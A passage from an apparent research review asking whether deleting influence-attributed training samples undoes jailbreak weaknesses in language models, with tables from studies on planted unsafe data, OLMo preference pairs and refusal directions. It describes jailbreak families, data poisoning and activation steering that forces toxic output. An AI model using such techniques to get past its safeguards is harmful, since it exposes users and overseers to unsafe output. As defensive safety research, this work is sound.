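Coalson and colleagues ran one adversarial test on Pythia-410M, using machine-optimised strings of characters to push the model towards 100 highly toxic completions. The attack succeeded 22% of the time against the model trained with the penalty, and 39–43% of the time against the unchanged model and one given ordinary preference training. This is encouraging, but the test only targeted toxic text, the same behaviour the penalty had targeted, and the penalty does more than delete training samples.

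### Why influence scores may predict deletion poorly

Researchers had doubts about influence scores well before these experiments. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter chat models, Llama 2 and Mistral, on 20 harmful question-and-answer pairs mixed with about 230 harmless ones. This raised Llama 2's rate of harmful answers from 0.24% to over 90%. The researchers then tried to trace new harmful answers back to the 20 pairs.

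On Llama 2, three gradient methods ranked a harmful pair first less than 8% of the time. A simple comparison of the model's internal representations did so 98% of the time, but only about half of its top 20 samples were harmful on Llama 2, and 16% on Mistral. A developer who deleted those 20 samples would have left much of the harmful data in place.

Li and colleagues offer three explanations for the failures, one of which is approximation error. If the damping constant λ is much larger than the Hessian H, then (H + λI)⁻¹ is close to I/λ, and the score reduces to a plain gradient product. They argue that this happens because H has low rank in the models they tested, which means that the loss curves in only a few directions. But low rank alone doesn't justify replacing the inverse with I/λ, because the gradients may lie in those few directions. For example, if λ is 0.1 and the curvature in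 one of them is 4, the correct formula divides by 4.1, while the approximation divides by 0.1.

The paper also points out that it is hard to tell when fine-tuning has converged, and that gradients near the end of training can be unstable. The accuracy of the gradient methods varied during training, while the comparison of representations stayed accurate.

Their last explanation, which they consider the most fundamental, is that changes in parameters don't track changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmless data and on harmful data moved Llama 2's parameters by the same distance, 0.13, but only the harmful data broke its safety training. But distance doesn't capture the direction of the change. The influence score multiplies the predicted shift in the parameters by ∇f, so two shifts of equal length can receive very different scores. The finding is a good reason to distrust distance as a measure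 of influence, but a weaker reason to distrust the formula.

These experiments are now mostly of historical interest. Li and colleagues did not test EK-FAC, which the newer studies use. In their harmful-data experiment, they measured only whether the methods found the right samples, and did not delete those samples and retrain the model.

A more basic objection applies to EK-FAC too. Because language models seldom reach the minimum that the formula assumes, the score describes a constrained change to the finished model and not a fresh training run. Starting from the finished parameters θ₀, it estimates the effect of moving to the θ that minimises

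(average change in the model's outputs) − (1/N)L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖².

The middle term makes the model worse at sample z, while the other two keep its outputs and parameters close to where they were. Together, the terms describe a model that has learned z and then forgets it with as little other change as possible. A model retrained without z never learns from that sample, but it may learn the same thing from others.

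Influence scores can greatly underestimate the effect of deleting many samples together. Suppose the shop's data contains 40 role-play chats, each of which adds 0.1 to the log-odds of a leak, and nothing else affects those odds. The log-odds are then 4, so the assistant leaks the code 98% of the time. Deleting 20 of the chats lowers the log-odds to 2, but the assistant still leaks 88% of the time. Deleting all 40 lowers the rate to 50%, whereas the influence scores predict a fall to only 91%. The scores extend a straight line from the finished model, where the leak rate is close to its ceiling and barely responds to a small change. Each chat gets a low score because the other 39 would keep the leak rate near 98% without it.

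### Were they the right samples?

One possible explanation for the failed deletions is that the scores found the right samples, but deleting them was the wrong intervention. Luo and colleagues make a careful version of this argument, saying that influential samples can shift the model's behaviour only when their responses are changed.

The formula helps to separate the two effects. The predicted effect on f is −I_f(z)/N for deleting a sample z, but for replacing it with a rewritten sample z′ it is

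[I_f(z′) − I_f(z)]/N.

The difference is I_f(z′)/N, which depends on the new response and not on the old one. Rewriting a sample can therefore succeed even if the original had no effect.

Luo and colleagues recomputed the score of each selected sample with an abstention as its response, holding the model, f and the curvature fixed. The scores rose sharply, and samples that had supposedly discouraged abstention now seemed to encourage it. This fits the idea that the new response accounts for most of the effect.

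The choice of samples to rewrite still mattered. On OLMo2-1B, rewriting samples chosen with EK-FAC had larger and longer-lasting effects than rewriting samples chosen by plain gradient products, cosine similarity, training loss or chance. So EK-FAC scores can be used to find instructions where a new response has an unusually large effect.

A developer who plans to delete samples also needs to know the direction of each sample's effect, and the evidence that the scores give this direction is much weaker. Rewriting samples from either end of the ranking as abstentions made the models abstain more. Ranking samples by the size of their scores and ignoring the sign also worked well. Samples from both ends were unusually close to the models' internal representation of unanswerable questions. This suggests that the scores work well for finding samples related to abstention, but less well for identifying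 which of them teach it.

The sign also varied between models. Between 12.5% and 15.2% of the bottom-ranked samples for Gemma3-4B were among the top-ranked samples for each of the other three models, compared with 2.5% expected by chance. A developer might therefore want to delete a sample from one model's training data but keep it in another's.

The choice of samples sometimes made little difference to safety scores. When Luo and colleagues rewrote the top-ranked samples to comply with their instructions, the WildJailbreak score fell from 0.792 to 0.334. Rewriting random samples lowered it to 0.346. The gap was much larger on HarmBench, where the score was 0.416 after rewriting the top-ranked samples and 0.631 after rewriting random ones. Deletion is a weaker intervention than rewriting, but the experiments do not establish that the deleted samples caused the behaviour.

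### What a defence that only deletes can achieve

Deleting samples can remove what they taught the assistant, but it cannot make the assistant safer than it would have been without them. In the example with 40 chats, the assistant leaked half the time before it was trained on them, and deleting all 40 returns it to that rate. Rewriting 20 of them as equally strong refusals gives the same rate, and rewriting all 40 cuts it to 2%.

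Deleting fine-tuning samples may do little if the model learned the behaviour before fine-tuning. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee tried to remove several habits that OLMo seemed to pick up in fine-tuning, such as using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. Filtering out the samples that seemed most responsible had little effect on most of these habits. Many of the habits also appeared when Rosser and Lee trained the model on coding problems alone. They suspect that the model had learned the habits earlier, and that almost any fine-tuning brings them out by making it behave like an assistant. Filtering worked much better on refusal, the main exception. That is a hopeful sign that refusal depends on identifiable fine-tuning samples, but deleting those samples makes a model refuse less, and the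 shop needs it to refuse more.

Deletion works better when the behaviour has a narrow cause. In a test by Rosser and Lee, half the data was risky financial advice, and deleting exactly that half cut the rate of misaligned answers from 19% to zero. Deleting the samples chosen by a language-model judge that read them worked equally well. Deleting the same number of samples by EK-FAC score cut the rate only to 12%, and deleting random samples cut it to 14%. The scores missed nearly 30% of the bad data, which was evidently enough to sustain the behaviour. Deletion also worked for Kowal and colleagues when they had mixed in the bad data themselves. Gains on ordinary data can be modest. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* reports that filtering a set of human preferences raised the retrained model's accuracy by 1.5%.

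The shop's developer could go further by rewriting the leaked answers as refusals, or by swapping the labels if the samples are preference pairs. Either change would teach the assistant something new, and so could make it safer than it was before fine-tuning. But the developer would have to decide what the assistant should say in each case, and the XSTest results suggest that careless refusals would turn away honest customers. What the assistant learns may also be reversible. Coalson and colleagues found that their penalty had left Pythia-1B with an internal direction that suppressed toxic text. When they shifted the model's activations in the opposite direction, it produced a toxic completion for every test prompt.

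## What happened on prompts that did not guide the removal?

Even if the shop's assistant no longer leaks the code on the prompts that guided the deletions, the developer still has to test it on held-out prompts.

Only a few groups have retrained a model without the harmful samples and then tested it on prompts that did not guide the removal. The protection often extended to new requests similar to those that did, especially when the harmful samples formed one distinct batch. There is much less evidence about unfamiliar kinds of attack.

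### Planted samples

Pan and colleagues took the 97 unsafe pairs for their first planting experiment from ToxicChat, which contains real users' messages to a chatbot, labelled for toxicity and attempted jailbreaks. The 65 pairs for the second came from XSTest-Response, a set of labelled model answers to the XSTest prompts. They hid both sets among conversations from UltraChat, a large collection of harmless instructions and answers. (They put the planted share below 0.025%, but their own counts give 0.23% and 0.16%.)

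The data also included 127 safe pairs from ToxicChat and 121 from XSTest-Response, in which the user asks for something unsafe and the answer refuses or defuses the request. Developers use such pairs to teach refusal. They make the unsafe pairs harder to find because both kinds cover the same subjects and differ mainly in the answer, so a method that ranked samples by subject alone would delete both.

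After deleting the 100 highest-ranked samples and retraining, Pan and colleagues got these results on the held-out prompts:

| Held-out prompts | Model | Harmful answers before removal | Harmful answers after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | Llama-3-8B | 28 of 30 (93.3%) | 26 of 30 (86.7%) |
| ToxicChat | Gemma-2-9B | 27 of 30 (90.0%) | 20 of 30 (66.7%) |
| XSTest | Llama-3-8B | 10 of 20 (50%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |
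| XSTest | Gemma-2-9B | 20 of 20 (100%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |

Removal nearly eliminated harmful answers in the XSTest experiment, but on ToxicChat it changed the outcome for only two of Llama's 30 prompts. One possible reason is the fixed number of deletions. Deleting 100 samples can remove all 65 planted XSTest pairs even if 35 of the deletions are wrong, but it can remove all 97 ToxicChat pairs only if no more than three are wrong. In one of the Llama-3-8B experiments, 51 of the 100 highest-ranked samples were unsafe. At that rate, 46 of the ToxicChat pairs would stay in the training data, compared with 14 of the XSTest pairs.

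The prompts differ too. XSTest's harmful prompts are mostly short, plain questions, while ToxicChat includes messages from users who were trying to get round a chatbot's safeguards. Removal therefore seems to have worked best on the prompts that least resemble jailbreaks. But each test used only 20 or 30 prompts, too few to separate these explanations.

Pan and colleagues also trained models on the harmless conversations alone, and these had significantly lower attack success rates than the models trained on the mixture. This confirms that the planted data did harm, so there was a definite harm for deletion to undo. The shop's developer can't be sure that any of their own training data did similar harm.

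The test was also easier than the shop's own would be, because the confirmed unsafe samples used to choose what to delete came from the same collection as the test prompts.

### Does attribution do better than reading the data?

A developer could use a classifier to flag harmful text instead of using attribution. Pan and colleagues compared their attribution method with three such classifiers (OpenAI's moderation service, Llama-Guard-3-8B and WildGuard) and with GradSafe, which examines gradients in the parts of a model that matter most for safety. They report that their method found the planted samples more accurately, by up to 7.5% on their main measure, and that retraining without the samples it flagged produced safer models.

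However, their method, unlike the classifiers, had hand-checked samples from the batch it was meant to find. A fairer comparison would also give the classifiers those samples, perhaps as training data. The result supports combining a classifier, a human check and attribution, but how much attribution contributes on its own is uncertain.

*Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation*, a revised version of the work, appeared at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026 with a different method. The researchers still compare training samples with a small set of unsafe target examples, but they now first try to remove the influence of neutral words from both. The comparison can use either gradients or hidden states (the model's internal activations). They report that the new method improves attribution significantly and beats the best earlier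 methods, most of which rely on classifiers, at filtering jailbreak data and detecting gender bias. The retraining results in the table come from the February 2025 method, so they can't be used to judge the new one.

In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) turned a similar experiment into a benchmark for attribution methods. They mixed fewer than 100 unsafe samples from ToxicChat, XSTest-Response or JailbreakBench into 10,000 UltraChat conversations, then used separate examples from the same unsafe collections as the guide. The rest of the training data is ordinary conversation in their "homogeneous" setting, and the "heterogeneous" setting adds safe answers to unsafe requests.

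If the shop's data were homogeneous, every chat that mentions a discount code would be a leak, so a developer could find the leaks by searching for those mentions. But the shop has trained its assistant to keep codes secret, so its data also includes chats in which the assistant refuses a customer's request for a code. Attribution methods did substantially worse on heterogeneous data like this.

Jiao and colleagues also found that no attribution method was best across all their tasks, and that a classifier sometimes matched or beat attribution. Their main measure is how well a method finds the planted samples, which doesn't test whether a retrained model resists new prompts. Their retraining check deleted only the 30 highest-ranked samples. If the planted set is much larger than that, even a perfect ranking would leave most of it in place.

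Planted data may also be easier to find than the samples that weaken a model in practice. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* deals with fine-tuning data that looks harmless but makes a model more likely to follow malicious instructions, and searches for it using the model layers most sensitive to safety. A developer who can recover a batch of toxic conversations may still miss samples like these.

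### What if the developer could remove every bad sample?

The weak ToxicChat results could mean that attribution missed too many samples, or that deleting them would not have helped much. An older experiment separates these possibilities. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting Large Language Model Behavior via Influence Function*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 39,819 safe and 1,890 unsafe samples from Safe RLHF, a dataset with safety labels. They removed the unsafe samples by hand and retrained. Because this did not depend on influence scores, it gives a rough idea of what a perfect filter could achieve.

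The 92 guide prompts were chosen from those whose answers became much more harmful when the unsafe samples were added to the training data. The models were then tested on another 91 prompts. A separate model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for harmfulness, so the figures below are average scores, not attack success rates.

| Model | Harmfulness on guide prompts | Harmfulness on unseen prompts |
|---|---|---|
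| Trained with the unsafe samples | 0.784 | 0.723 |
| Retrained without them | 0.608 | 0.630 |
| Fine-tuned on corrected answers | 0.657 | 0.727 |
| Preference-trained on corrected answers | 0.622 | 0.717 |
| Corrected with influence scores (LANCET) | 0.616 | 0.587 |

Removing all the unsafe samples lowered the score by 0.176 on the prompts that guided the removal, but by 0.093 on unseen prompts, about half as much.

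Part of this gap exists because Zhang and colleagues chose guide prompts that the unsafe data had worsened most, so these prompts had the most to gain from its removal. Suppose the shop's developer collected the messages that began to cause leaks after a bad batch of chats entered the training data. Removing the batch would help with those messages but not with messages that had caused leaks all along. A drop on the guide prompts can therefore overstate the benefit even if the deletion works as intended.

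Removing the the training samples also made the model less harmful on unseen prompts, though the effect was smaller than on the prompts that guided the removal. The researchers also trained two models on corrected answers, obtained with the help of GPT-4o, to prompts that had produced bad ones. This worked on the guide prompts, where preference training did almost as well as removal, but on unseen prompts both models were about as harmful as the uncorrected one.

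This is probably the best argument for looking at the training data. If the shop's developer teaches the assistant a better reply to each message that has caused a leak, the assistant may learn only those replies. Removing chats that encouraged leaking could help with messages the developer hasn't seen. The error ranges in this experiment are too large to be sure of the models' exact order.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with other data and models. Complete removal lowered harmfulness on unseen prompts each time, by very different amounts:

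| Dataset | Model | With unsafe samples | Retrained without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | OPT-2.7B | 0.326 | 0.121 |
| BeaverTails | Llama2-7B | 0.391 | 0.172 |
| Anthropic-HH | OPT-2.7B | 0.708 | 0.472 |
| Anthropic-HH | Llama2-7B | 0.597 | 0.485 |

The paper describes some of its test prompts as out-of-distribution, but the unseen prompts come from the same datasets as the training samples. Most are also plain harmful questions, with no special attempt to get around the model's safety training.

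### Overfitting to the guide prompts

LANCET, the method Zhang and colleagues propose, uses influence scores to find samples that encourage the harmful answers and samples that discourage them. It then trains the existing model further, without deleting any samples, to make the responses in the first group less likely relative to those in the second, while keeping the model's behaviour on other samples close to what it was. Like rewriting samples, this can in principle do better than deletion.

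LANCET did slightly better than complete removal on the unseen Safe RLHF prompts and about as well on the other two datasets. One supporting experiment is more relevant to the shop because it changed only how the guide prompts factored into the scores.

In one version, the researchers calculated influence scores for each guide prompt separately. In the other, they grouped similar prompts and calculated scores for each group. These were the results:

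| How the scores used the guide prompts | Harmfulness on guide prompts | Harmfulness on unseen prompts |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 0.581 | 0.657 |
| In groups | 0.616 | 0.587 |

Scoring the prompts one at a time worked better on the prompts that guided the removal but worse on unseen ones, so a developer who checked only the guide prompts would have chosen the wrong version.

Zhang and colleagues explain this by noting that when one answer becomes more likely, others must become less likely. If someone asks how to make money illegally, a training sample that makes the model more likely to suggest robbery may make it less likely to suggest drug dealing. The robbery sample looks protective when judged against an answer about drug dealing. Grouping the prompts reduces this mistake because the sample has to look protective against several harmful answers at once.

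The same problem could affect deletion. Suppose one of the shop's leaked replies gives the code outright and another gives it as a riddle. A training chat that teaches the assistant to write riddles would lower the probability of the direct reply, so a developer who scored the chat against that reply alone might keep it. Averaging the chat's scores over both replies would make this mistake less likely, but it wouldn't help with a third way of leaking the code that neither reply resembles.

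The experiments also give some evidence that influence scores select useful samples. Zhang and colleagues applied the same unlearning method (further training intended to make a model forget certain samples) to samples chosen either by shared words or by EK-FAC influence scores. On the unseen BeaverTails prompts, which had not guided the choice of samples, EK-FAC lowered harmfulness to 0.158 for OPT-2.7B and 0.194 for Llama2-7B, a modest improvement over the 0.201 and 0.221 for word matching.

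A cruder form of unlearning produced the lowest harmfulness score on Safe RLHF, 0.104 on unseen prompts. The score was this low because the method damaged the model so badly that its output became chaotic. The model's helpfulness score fell from 0.474 to 0.035.

### A weakness that nobody planted

In all of these experiments, researchers added the harmful data themselves. Xiao and Aranguri instead studied a weakness in OLMo 2 7B that arose by accident and let a harmless formatting instruction work as a jailbreak.

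The cause seems to be how the model's developers built the preference data. For each prompt, they collected answers from models in a pool of 20 and had GPT-4o grade them. They labeled the highest-graded answer as preferred and a random one of the others as rejected. If a less cautious model answered a harmful request and a more cautious one refused, GPT-4o could grade the harmful answer higher. Xiao and Aranguri found many such pairs near the top of their ranking, often with detailed instructions about tone or format. Several of the requests were fairly mild, such as one for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance.

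Xiao and Aranguri took their guide and test prompts from different sources. For the guide, they had the language model Grok 4 write harmful requests, added formatting instructions from a list of 12 they had written by hand, and kept the 150 prompts that triggered the new behaviour. For the test, they searched a million real conversations for messages with an added formatting constraint, used a language model to pick out the harmful requests, and sampled 120 of them. This is a better test than holding back some of Grok's prompts, because the deletions can't succeed just by matching Grok's writing style.

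GPT-5-mini rated 100 answers to each test prompt, and a human who checked 500 of the ratings agreed with 90.6% of them. Before any removal, 7.6% of answers were harmful. The rate varied widely between prompts, and the model complied with one published example 95% of the time.

The table gives the percentage of harmful answers after Xiao and Aranguri changed the preference data and retrained. "Switching" means swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a pair instead of deleting the pair.

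| How they ranked the pairs | Delete 3,000 | Delete 12,000 | Delete 30,000 | Switch 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.8% | 8.2% | 6.7% | 5.0% |
| LESS | 3.8% | 3.1% | 5.8% | 2.5% |
| Activation differences | 5.1% | 3.3% | 2.9% | 1.7% |
| Language-model judge | 3.5% | 3.9% | 3.6% | 3.7% |

Deleting the 30,000 pairs ranked highest by activation differences, about 8% of the data, cut harmful answers by about 62%, compared with about 13% when the same number were deleted at random. Targeted deletion therefore left 57% fewer harmful answers than random deletion, which is the more relevant figure for the shop.

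The control is imperfect because a random sample of the preference data contains mostly ordinary requests, while most of the top-ranked pairs contain harmful requests that the preferred answer fulfils. A stricter control would delete randomly chosen pairs that contain harmful requests. This would test whether the activation scores distinguish the pairs responsible for the harmful output from other pairs about harmful requests.

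The language-model judge gives some idea of what such a control might show. It rated the toxicity of the two answers in each pair and ranked the pairs by the difference, without using the guide prompts. Deleting the 3,000 top-ranked pairs, less than 1% of the data, lowered the rate to 3.5%. The best result from activation differences was 2.9%, after deleting ten times as many pairs. So a developer who knew nothing about formatting instructions could have achieved most of the improvement by deleting pairs in which a toxic answer was preferred to a safer one.

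A deletion chosen without the guide prompts can't overfit to them, which is encouraging for protection against unseen attacks. The result is less encouraging for attribution, which added only a little in this case. The judge would be less useful if the harmful answers were hard to recognise. For example, it might not flag a polite reply from the shop's assistant that contains a valid discount code.

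Deleting more pairs did not always help. LESS did well with 12,000 deletions but lost much of the benefit at 30,000. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that gradients become a noisy guide once the ranking reaches samples that are less like the target. Or the extra deletions may have included pairs that were teaching the model to refuse. Xiao and Aranguri didn't run an experiment that would distinguish between these explanations.

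### What the fixes cost

Xiao and Aranguri tested the retrained models on mathematics questions, instruction following and XSTest. The XSTest score here is the share of harmless requests a model refuses, so lower is better.

| Change to 30,000 pairs | Mathematics | Instruction following | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5% | 70.9% | 6.8% |
| Delete at random | 72.0% | 70.6% | 8.8% |
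| Delete by activation differences | 72.9% | 71.7% | 9.2% |
| Switch at random | 68.5% | 73.5% | 10.8% |
| Switch by activation differences | 68.2% | 73.7% | 11.2% |

Targeted deletion had no clear effect on mathematics or instruction following. The model refused harmless requests slightly more often, as it also did after random deletion. Switching lowered the mathematics score by about four points regardless of which pairs the researchers switched. These side effects seem to come mainly from changing a large part of the preference data, and little from removing the harmful pairs.

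Switching 30,000 pairs chosen by activation differences gave a lower rate of harmful answers than deleting them, but switching 12,000 left the rate at 6.3%. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that the model needs a minimum number of correct examples to overcome the remaining bad ones. That can't be the whole explanation, because switching 12,000 pairs chosen by LESS lowered the rate to 2.6%.

Skipping preference training would also have avoided the problem, since the earlier model almost never answered these prompts. But that model scored only 53.8% in mathematics and refused 14.4% of harmless requests. Deletion kept the benefits of preference training and removed most of the weakness that training introduced, although more than a third of the harmful answers remained.

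### Removing a whole source

The largest improvement came from deleting data according to which language model had written it. For each of the 20 models in the pool, Xiao and Aranguri counted how many of its preferred answers appeared among the 3,000 highest-ranked pairs. They then deleted every pair containing an answer from any of the four most over-represented models.

The best version of this approach ranked pairs by their closest match to any one guide prompt. It reduced harmful answers from 7.6% to 1.2% without hurting mathematics performance. Oddly, the same ranking was much less effective for choosing individual pairs to delete. Deleting 30,000 of them left the rate at 4.5%.

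Deleting an entire source also removes pairs that the ranking missed, which may explain the improvement. For example, if one supplier wrote the bad role-play chats in the shop's training data, the developer could discard everything from that supplier, including chats that encourage leaks in ways the guide prompts did not cover. This kind of deletion should depend less on the details of the known attacks.

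It also discards far more data. The four models removed in the best version had written 92,622 of the preferred answers, so the researchers deleted at least 24% of all pairs. The share is probably higher, because they also deleted pairs in which one of these models had written the rejected answer. They did not report results for removing four randomly chosen models, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from choosing the right sources and how much from training on a smaller or differently mixed dataset.

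The choice of sources also depended on the ranking method. InternLM-2.5-7B appeared in three of the four main lists, but the language-model judge chose four models that were not in the list based on activation differences. Deleting the judge's four sources still reduced harmful answers to 3.0%. A developer might therefore find several different sources to blame, and removing any of them might help.

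### How unfamiliar were the tests?

Xiao and Aranguri tried one variation on the original attack. They wrote a wider range of formatting instructions, added two at random to each request, and found the same general trends. This is useful evidence that the effect of the deletions was not limited to the original 12 instructions. But they used only 10 requests, and the new attack still consisted of adding harmless formatting instructions.

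The table places the main deletion results on the unfamiliarity scale set out at the start. It includes Luo and colleagues' safety experiment, in which deletion had little effect.

| Study | What guided the deletion | Held-out test | Degree of "unseen" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Confirmed unsafe training samples | 20 or 30 prompts from the same collection | New request | Attack success fell by 7 to 85 points |
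| Zhang and colleagues, complete removal | Safety labels | Unseen prompts from the same datasets | New request | Harmfulness score fell by 0.09 to 0.24 |
| Xiao and Aranguri | 150 generated prompts with formatting instructions | 120 prompts from real users | New request, written by different people | Harmful answers fell from 7.6% to 2.9% |
| Xiao and Aranguri, varied instructions | The same 150 prompts | 10 requests with other formatting instructions | New request, same family | Similar trends |
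| Luo and colleagues | Refusals of 300 harmful prompts | Jailbreaks collected online | Possibly a new family | Safety score fell slightly, from 0.693 to 0.677 |

None of these studies tested an adaptive attack on a model repaired by deletion. Luo and colleagues came closest to testing a new family of attacks, but a third of their guide prompts came from a jailbreak dataset that may use some of the same tactics as the online collection. Reddy and colleagues tested unfamiliar attack generators, but they did not use successful jailbreaks to guide their deletions. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have used jailbreaks to guide deletion and then tested the model on attacks from a different generator.

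The OLMo 2 results give reasons to expect either outcome from such a test. The direction that Xiao and Aranguri used to rank the pairs was specific to formatting instructions, so deleting pairs based on it might not protect against role-play or optimised strings of characters. But many of the pairs found with it rewarded the model for answering a harmful request when it could have refused, so removing them could help against other attacks too.

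Xiao and Aranguri found a possible test case in a newer model, OLMo 3 7B. On one group of harmful role-play prompts, preference training increased harmful answers from 39.3% to 70.0%. They didn't retrain this model with any data removed, so we don't know whether removing the responsible pairs would reverse the increase. Even if it did, the rate might only fall back to 39.3%, its level before preference training.

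## Do different jailbreaks share causes in the training data?

Deleting training samples identified using one kind of jailbreak can protect against another kind only if both depend on something the deletions change. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) listed as an open problem whether a model that becomes more robust to one category of jailbreak also becomes more robust to the others.

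The case for expecting transfer has three premises:

1. Different jailbreaks work by suppressing the same refusal mechanism.
2. Some training samples weaken that mechanism.
3. Deleting those samples strengthens it against every kind of jailbreak.

There is fairly good evidence that different jailbreaks share a mechanism, and some evidence that training samples can weaken it. There is almost no evidence that deleting training samples protects a model against every kind of attack.

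### One switch for refusal

*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, traces the idea of a common mechanism to Arditi and colleagues (2024), who found a single direction in a model's activations that largely controls refusal. Removing it stopped models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, tested whether different jailbreaks have similar effects inside a model. They used 25 kinds of jailbreak, 352 harmful requests and four chat models that are now several generations old. For each kind of jailbreak that worked well, they ran the requests with and without it, recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, and averaged the differences:

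v = average of (activations with the jailbreak − activations without it).

They then subtracted v from the model's activations while it answered jailbreak prompts of every kind. They chose only prompts that had already succeeded, so the attack success rate started at 100%. The table shows the average rate after the subtraction.

| Vector subtracted | Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen1.5 14B | MPT 7B |
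|---|---|---|---|---|
| From one kind of jailbreak (lowest to highest) | 0–13% | 0–14% | 0–0.4% | 0–11% |
| Random, same length | 66% | 57% | 61% | 71% |

A vector from one kind of jailbreak stopped nearly all the others. Even vectors from machine-optimised strings, which are meaningless to people, stopped role-play attacks. But the random vectors also stopped about a third of the attacks just by adding noise, sometimes by making the answers incoherent. When Ball and colleagues added the jailbreak vectors to plain harmful requests, the models complied with 27–93% of them, compared with 0–19% for random vectors.

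These experiments show that the jailbreaks have a similar effect, but not that they have the same cause. Suppose the shop's assistant leaks the code in role-play because of bad training chats, and leaks it in response to encoded messages because it never learned to refuse them. Pushing its activations towards refusal could stop both leaks, but deleting the chats would stop only the role-play leak.

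*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. It found that different types of refusal correspond to different directions in a model's activations, but steering the model along any of them raised the refusal rate in much the same way. Successful steering is therefore weak evidence of how a particular jailbreak worked.

*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) provides evidence against a common mechanism. It trained classifiers on a model's activations for nine kinds of attack and tested them on a tenth kind. Average accuracy was mostly below 70%, and often worse than guessing. The paper concludes that different jailbreaks exploit different features of a prompt. This is compatible with the results from Ball and colleagues if jailbreaks take different routes to the same failure to refuse. Training data could affect the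 separate routes or the shared failure, but only deletions that affect the shared failure would help against every route.

It is also unclear what different jailbreaks share. Ball and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks make a request seem less harmful to the model. Most successful jailbreaks did weaken the model's internal signal of harmfulness, but those that weakened it most were not the most successful. On Qwen, one role-play attack succeeded 97% of the time while weakening the signal relatively little. *Minionese* describes later work that separates this signal from the one for refusal and finds that a model can still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has suppressed its refusal.

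If jailbreaks suppress refusal, one remedy is to give the model several refusal directions, which *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) did through training. Jailbreaks weakened five of the directions by 10–58%, but did not suppress them all at the same time.

### Testing one direction on new datasets and new harms

A vision-language model accepts images as well as text, and adding an image can make it answer a harmful request that it would refuse in text alone. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, looked for a direction in the model's activations that distinguishes these jailbreaks from refusals. They averaged the activations for 50 successful jailbreaks, subtracted the average for 50 refusals, and scaled the result to length one to get the direction d.

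When a new prompt arrives, their defence compares the activations with and without the image. It measures how far the image has moved them along d and, if that movement accounts for enough of the total shift, subtracts it:

new activations = h − [(h − h₀) · d] d,

where h and h₀ are the activations with and without the image. The rest of the image's effect stays in place.

They computed d from three collections of harmful requests to check that it was not specific to one dataset. The table gives attack success rates for LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open vision-language model.

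| Tested on | No defence | Direction from HADES | Direction from MM-SafetyBench | Direction from RedTeam2K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HADES | 84.9% | 12.4% | 13.2% | 13.6% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 81.4% | 11.7% | 10.1% | 10.8% |
| RedTeam2K | 49.8% | 21.9% | 20.5% | 20.2% |

The source of the direction made almost no difference, but removing a random direction left the attack success rate on HADES at 84.2%. The direction also transferred between kinds of harm. For example, removing one computed only from requests about animal cruelty cut attack success on financial harm from 90.7% to 25.4%.

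The most relevant result for unfamiliar jailbreaks is that the defence cut the success rates of five adversarial attacks on LLaVA from 64–85% to 9–15%, although none of these attacks had supplied examples for d. Wei, Li and colleagues also report that the rate stayed low when an attacker knew how the defence worked.

However, all these attacks use an image, and the defence doesn't apply to text-only jailbreaks. The defence also changes the model's internal state directly each time the model reads a prompt, whereas deleting training samples happens only once, before training, and has to change the same state indirectly.

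### Unlearning without any jailbreak prompts

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied a problem closer to the shop's in *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, because they changed the model through training. They took 100 of the 200 standard harmful requests in HarmBench and wrote a harmful answer and a refusal for each. They added 1,000 ordinary conversations to preserve the model's other abilities, but included no jailbreak prompts.

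One group of models learned only the refusals. Others also unlearned the harmful answers. In the researchers' own version of unlearning, the loss for a harmful answer y to a request x is

−log σ(−β log[P(y|x) / P₀(y|x)]),

where P is the model's current probability for the answer, P₀ is its probability before training, β is a constant and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the answer becomes less likely, but it levels off near zero once P is far below P₀, unlike the penalty that Coalson and colleagues applied to toxic tokens.

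They tested the models on the other 100 HarmBench requests, both plain and with several families of jailbreak. These are the attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Form of the unseen request | No defence | Refusals only | Refusals and unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 25% | 17% | 0% |
| Ten handwritten jailbreaks | 67.8% | 54.3% | 0.8% |
| Automatically evolved prompts (AutoDAN) | 91% | 78% | 1% |
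| Optimised strings (GCG) | 73% | 68% | 4% |
| Prompts revised by another model (PAIR) | 80% | 69% | 15% |
| First words of the answer supplied (prefilling) | 87% | 88% | 0% |

Training on refusals barely helped against most jailbreaks, while unlearning stopped nearly all of them. The results for Mistral-7B were similar, though PAIR still succeeded 26% of the time. Both the requests and the jailbreaks were new to the models, so this is a test of a new family on this report's scale.

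Zhang, Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to similarities among harmful answers. Different jailbreaks for the same request look very different to a model, so learning to refuse one may not help with another, but they all lead to similar answers. Harmful answers to different requests also share phrases and have similar internal representations. After unlearning, the probability of the opening word "Here" fell from 23% to almost zero for one unseen harmful answer, but stayed at 93% for an answer about business etiquette in Japan.

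The influence scores are based on the probability of harmful answers, so if the answers to different jailbreaks have more in common than the prompts, training samples selected with one jailbreak may also influence the answers to others.

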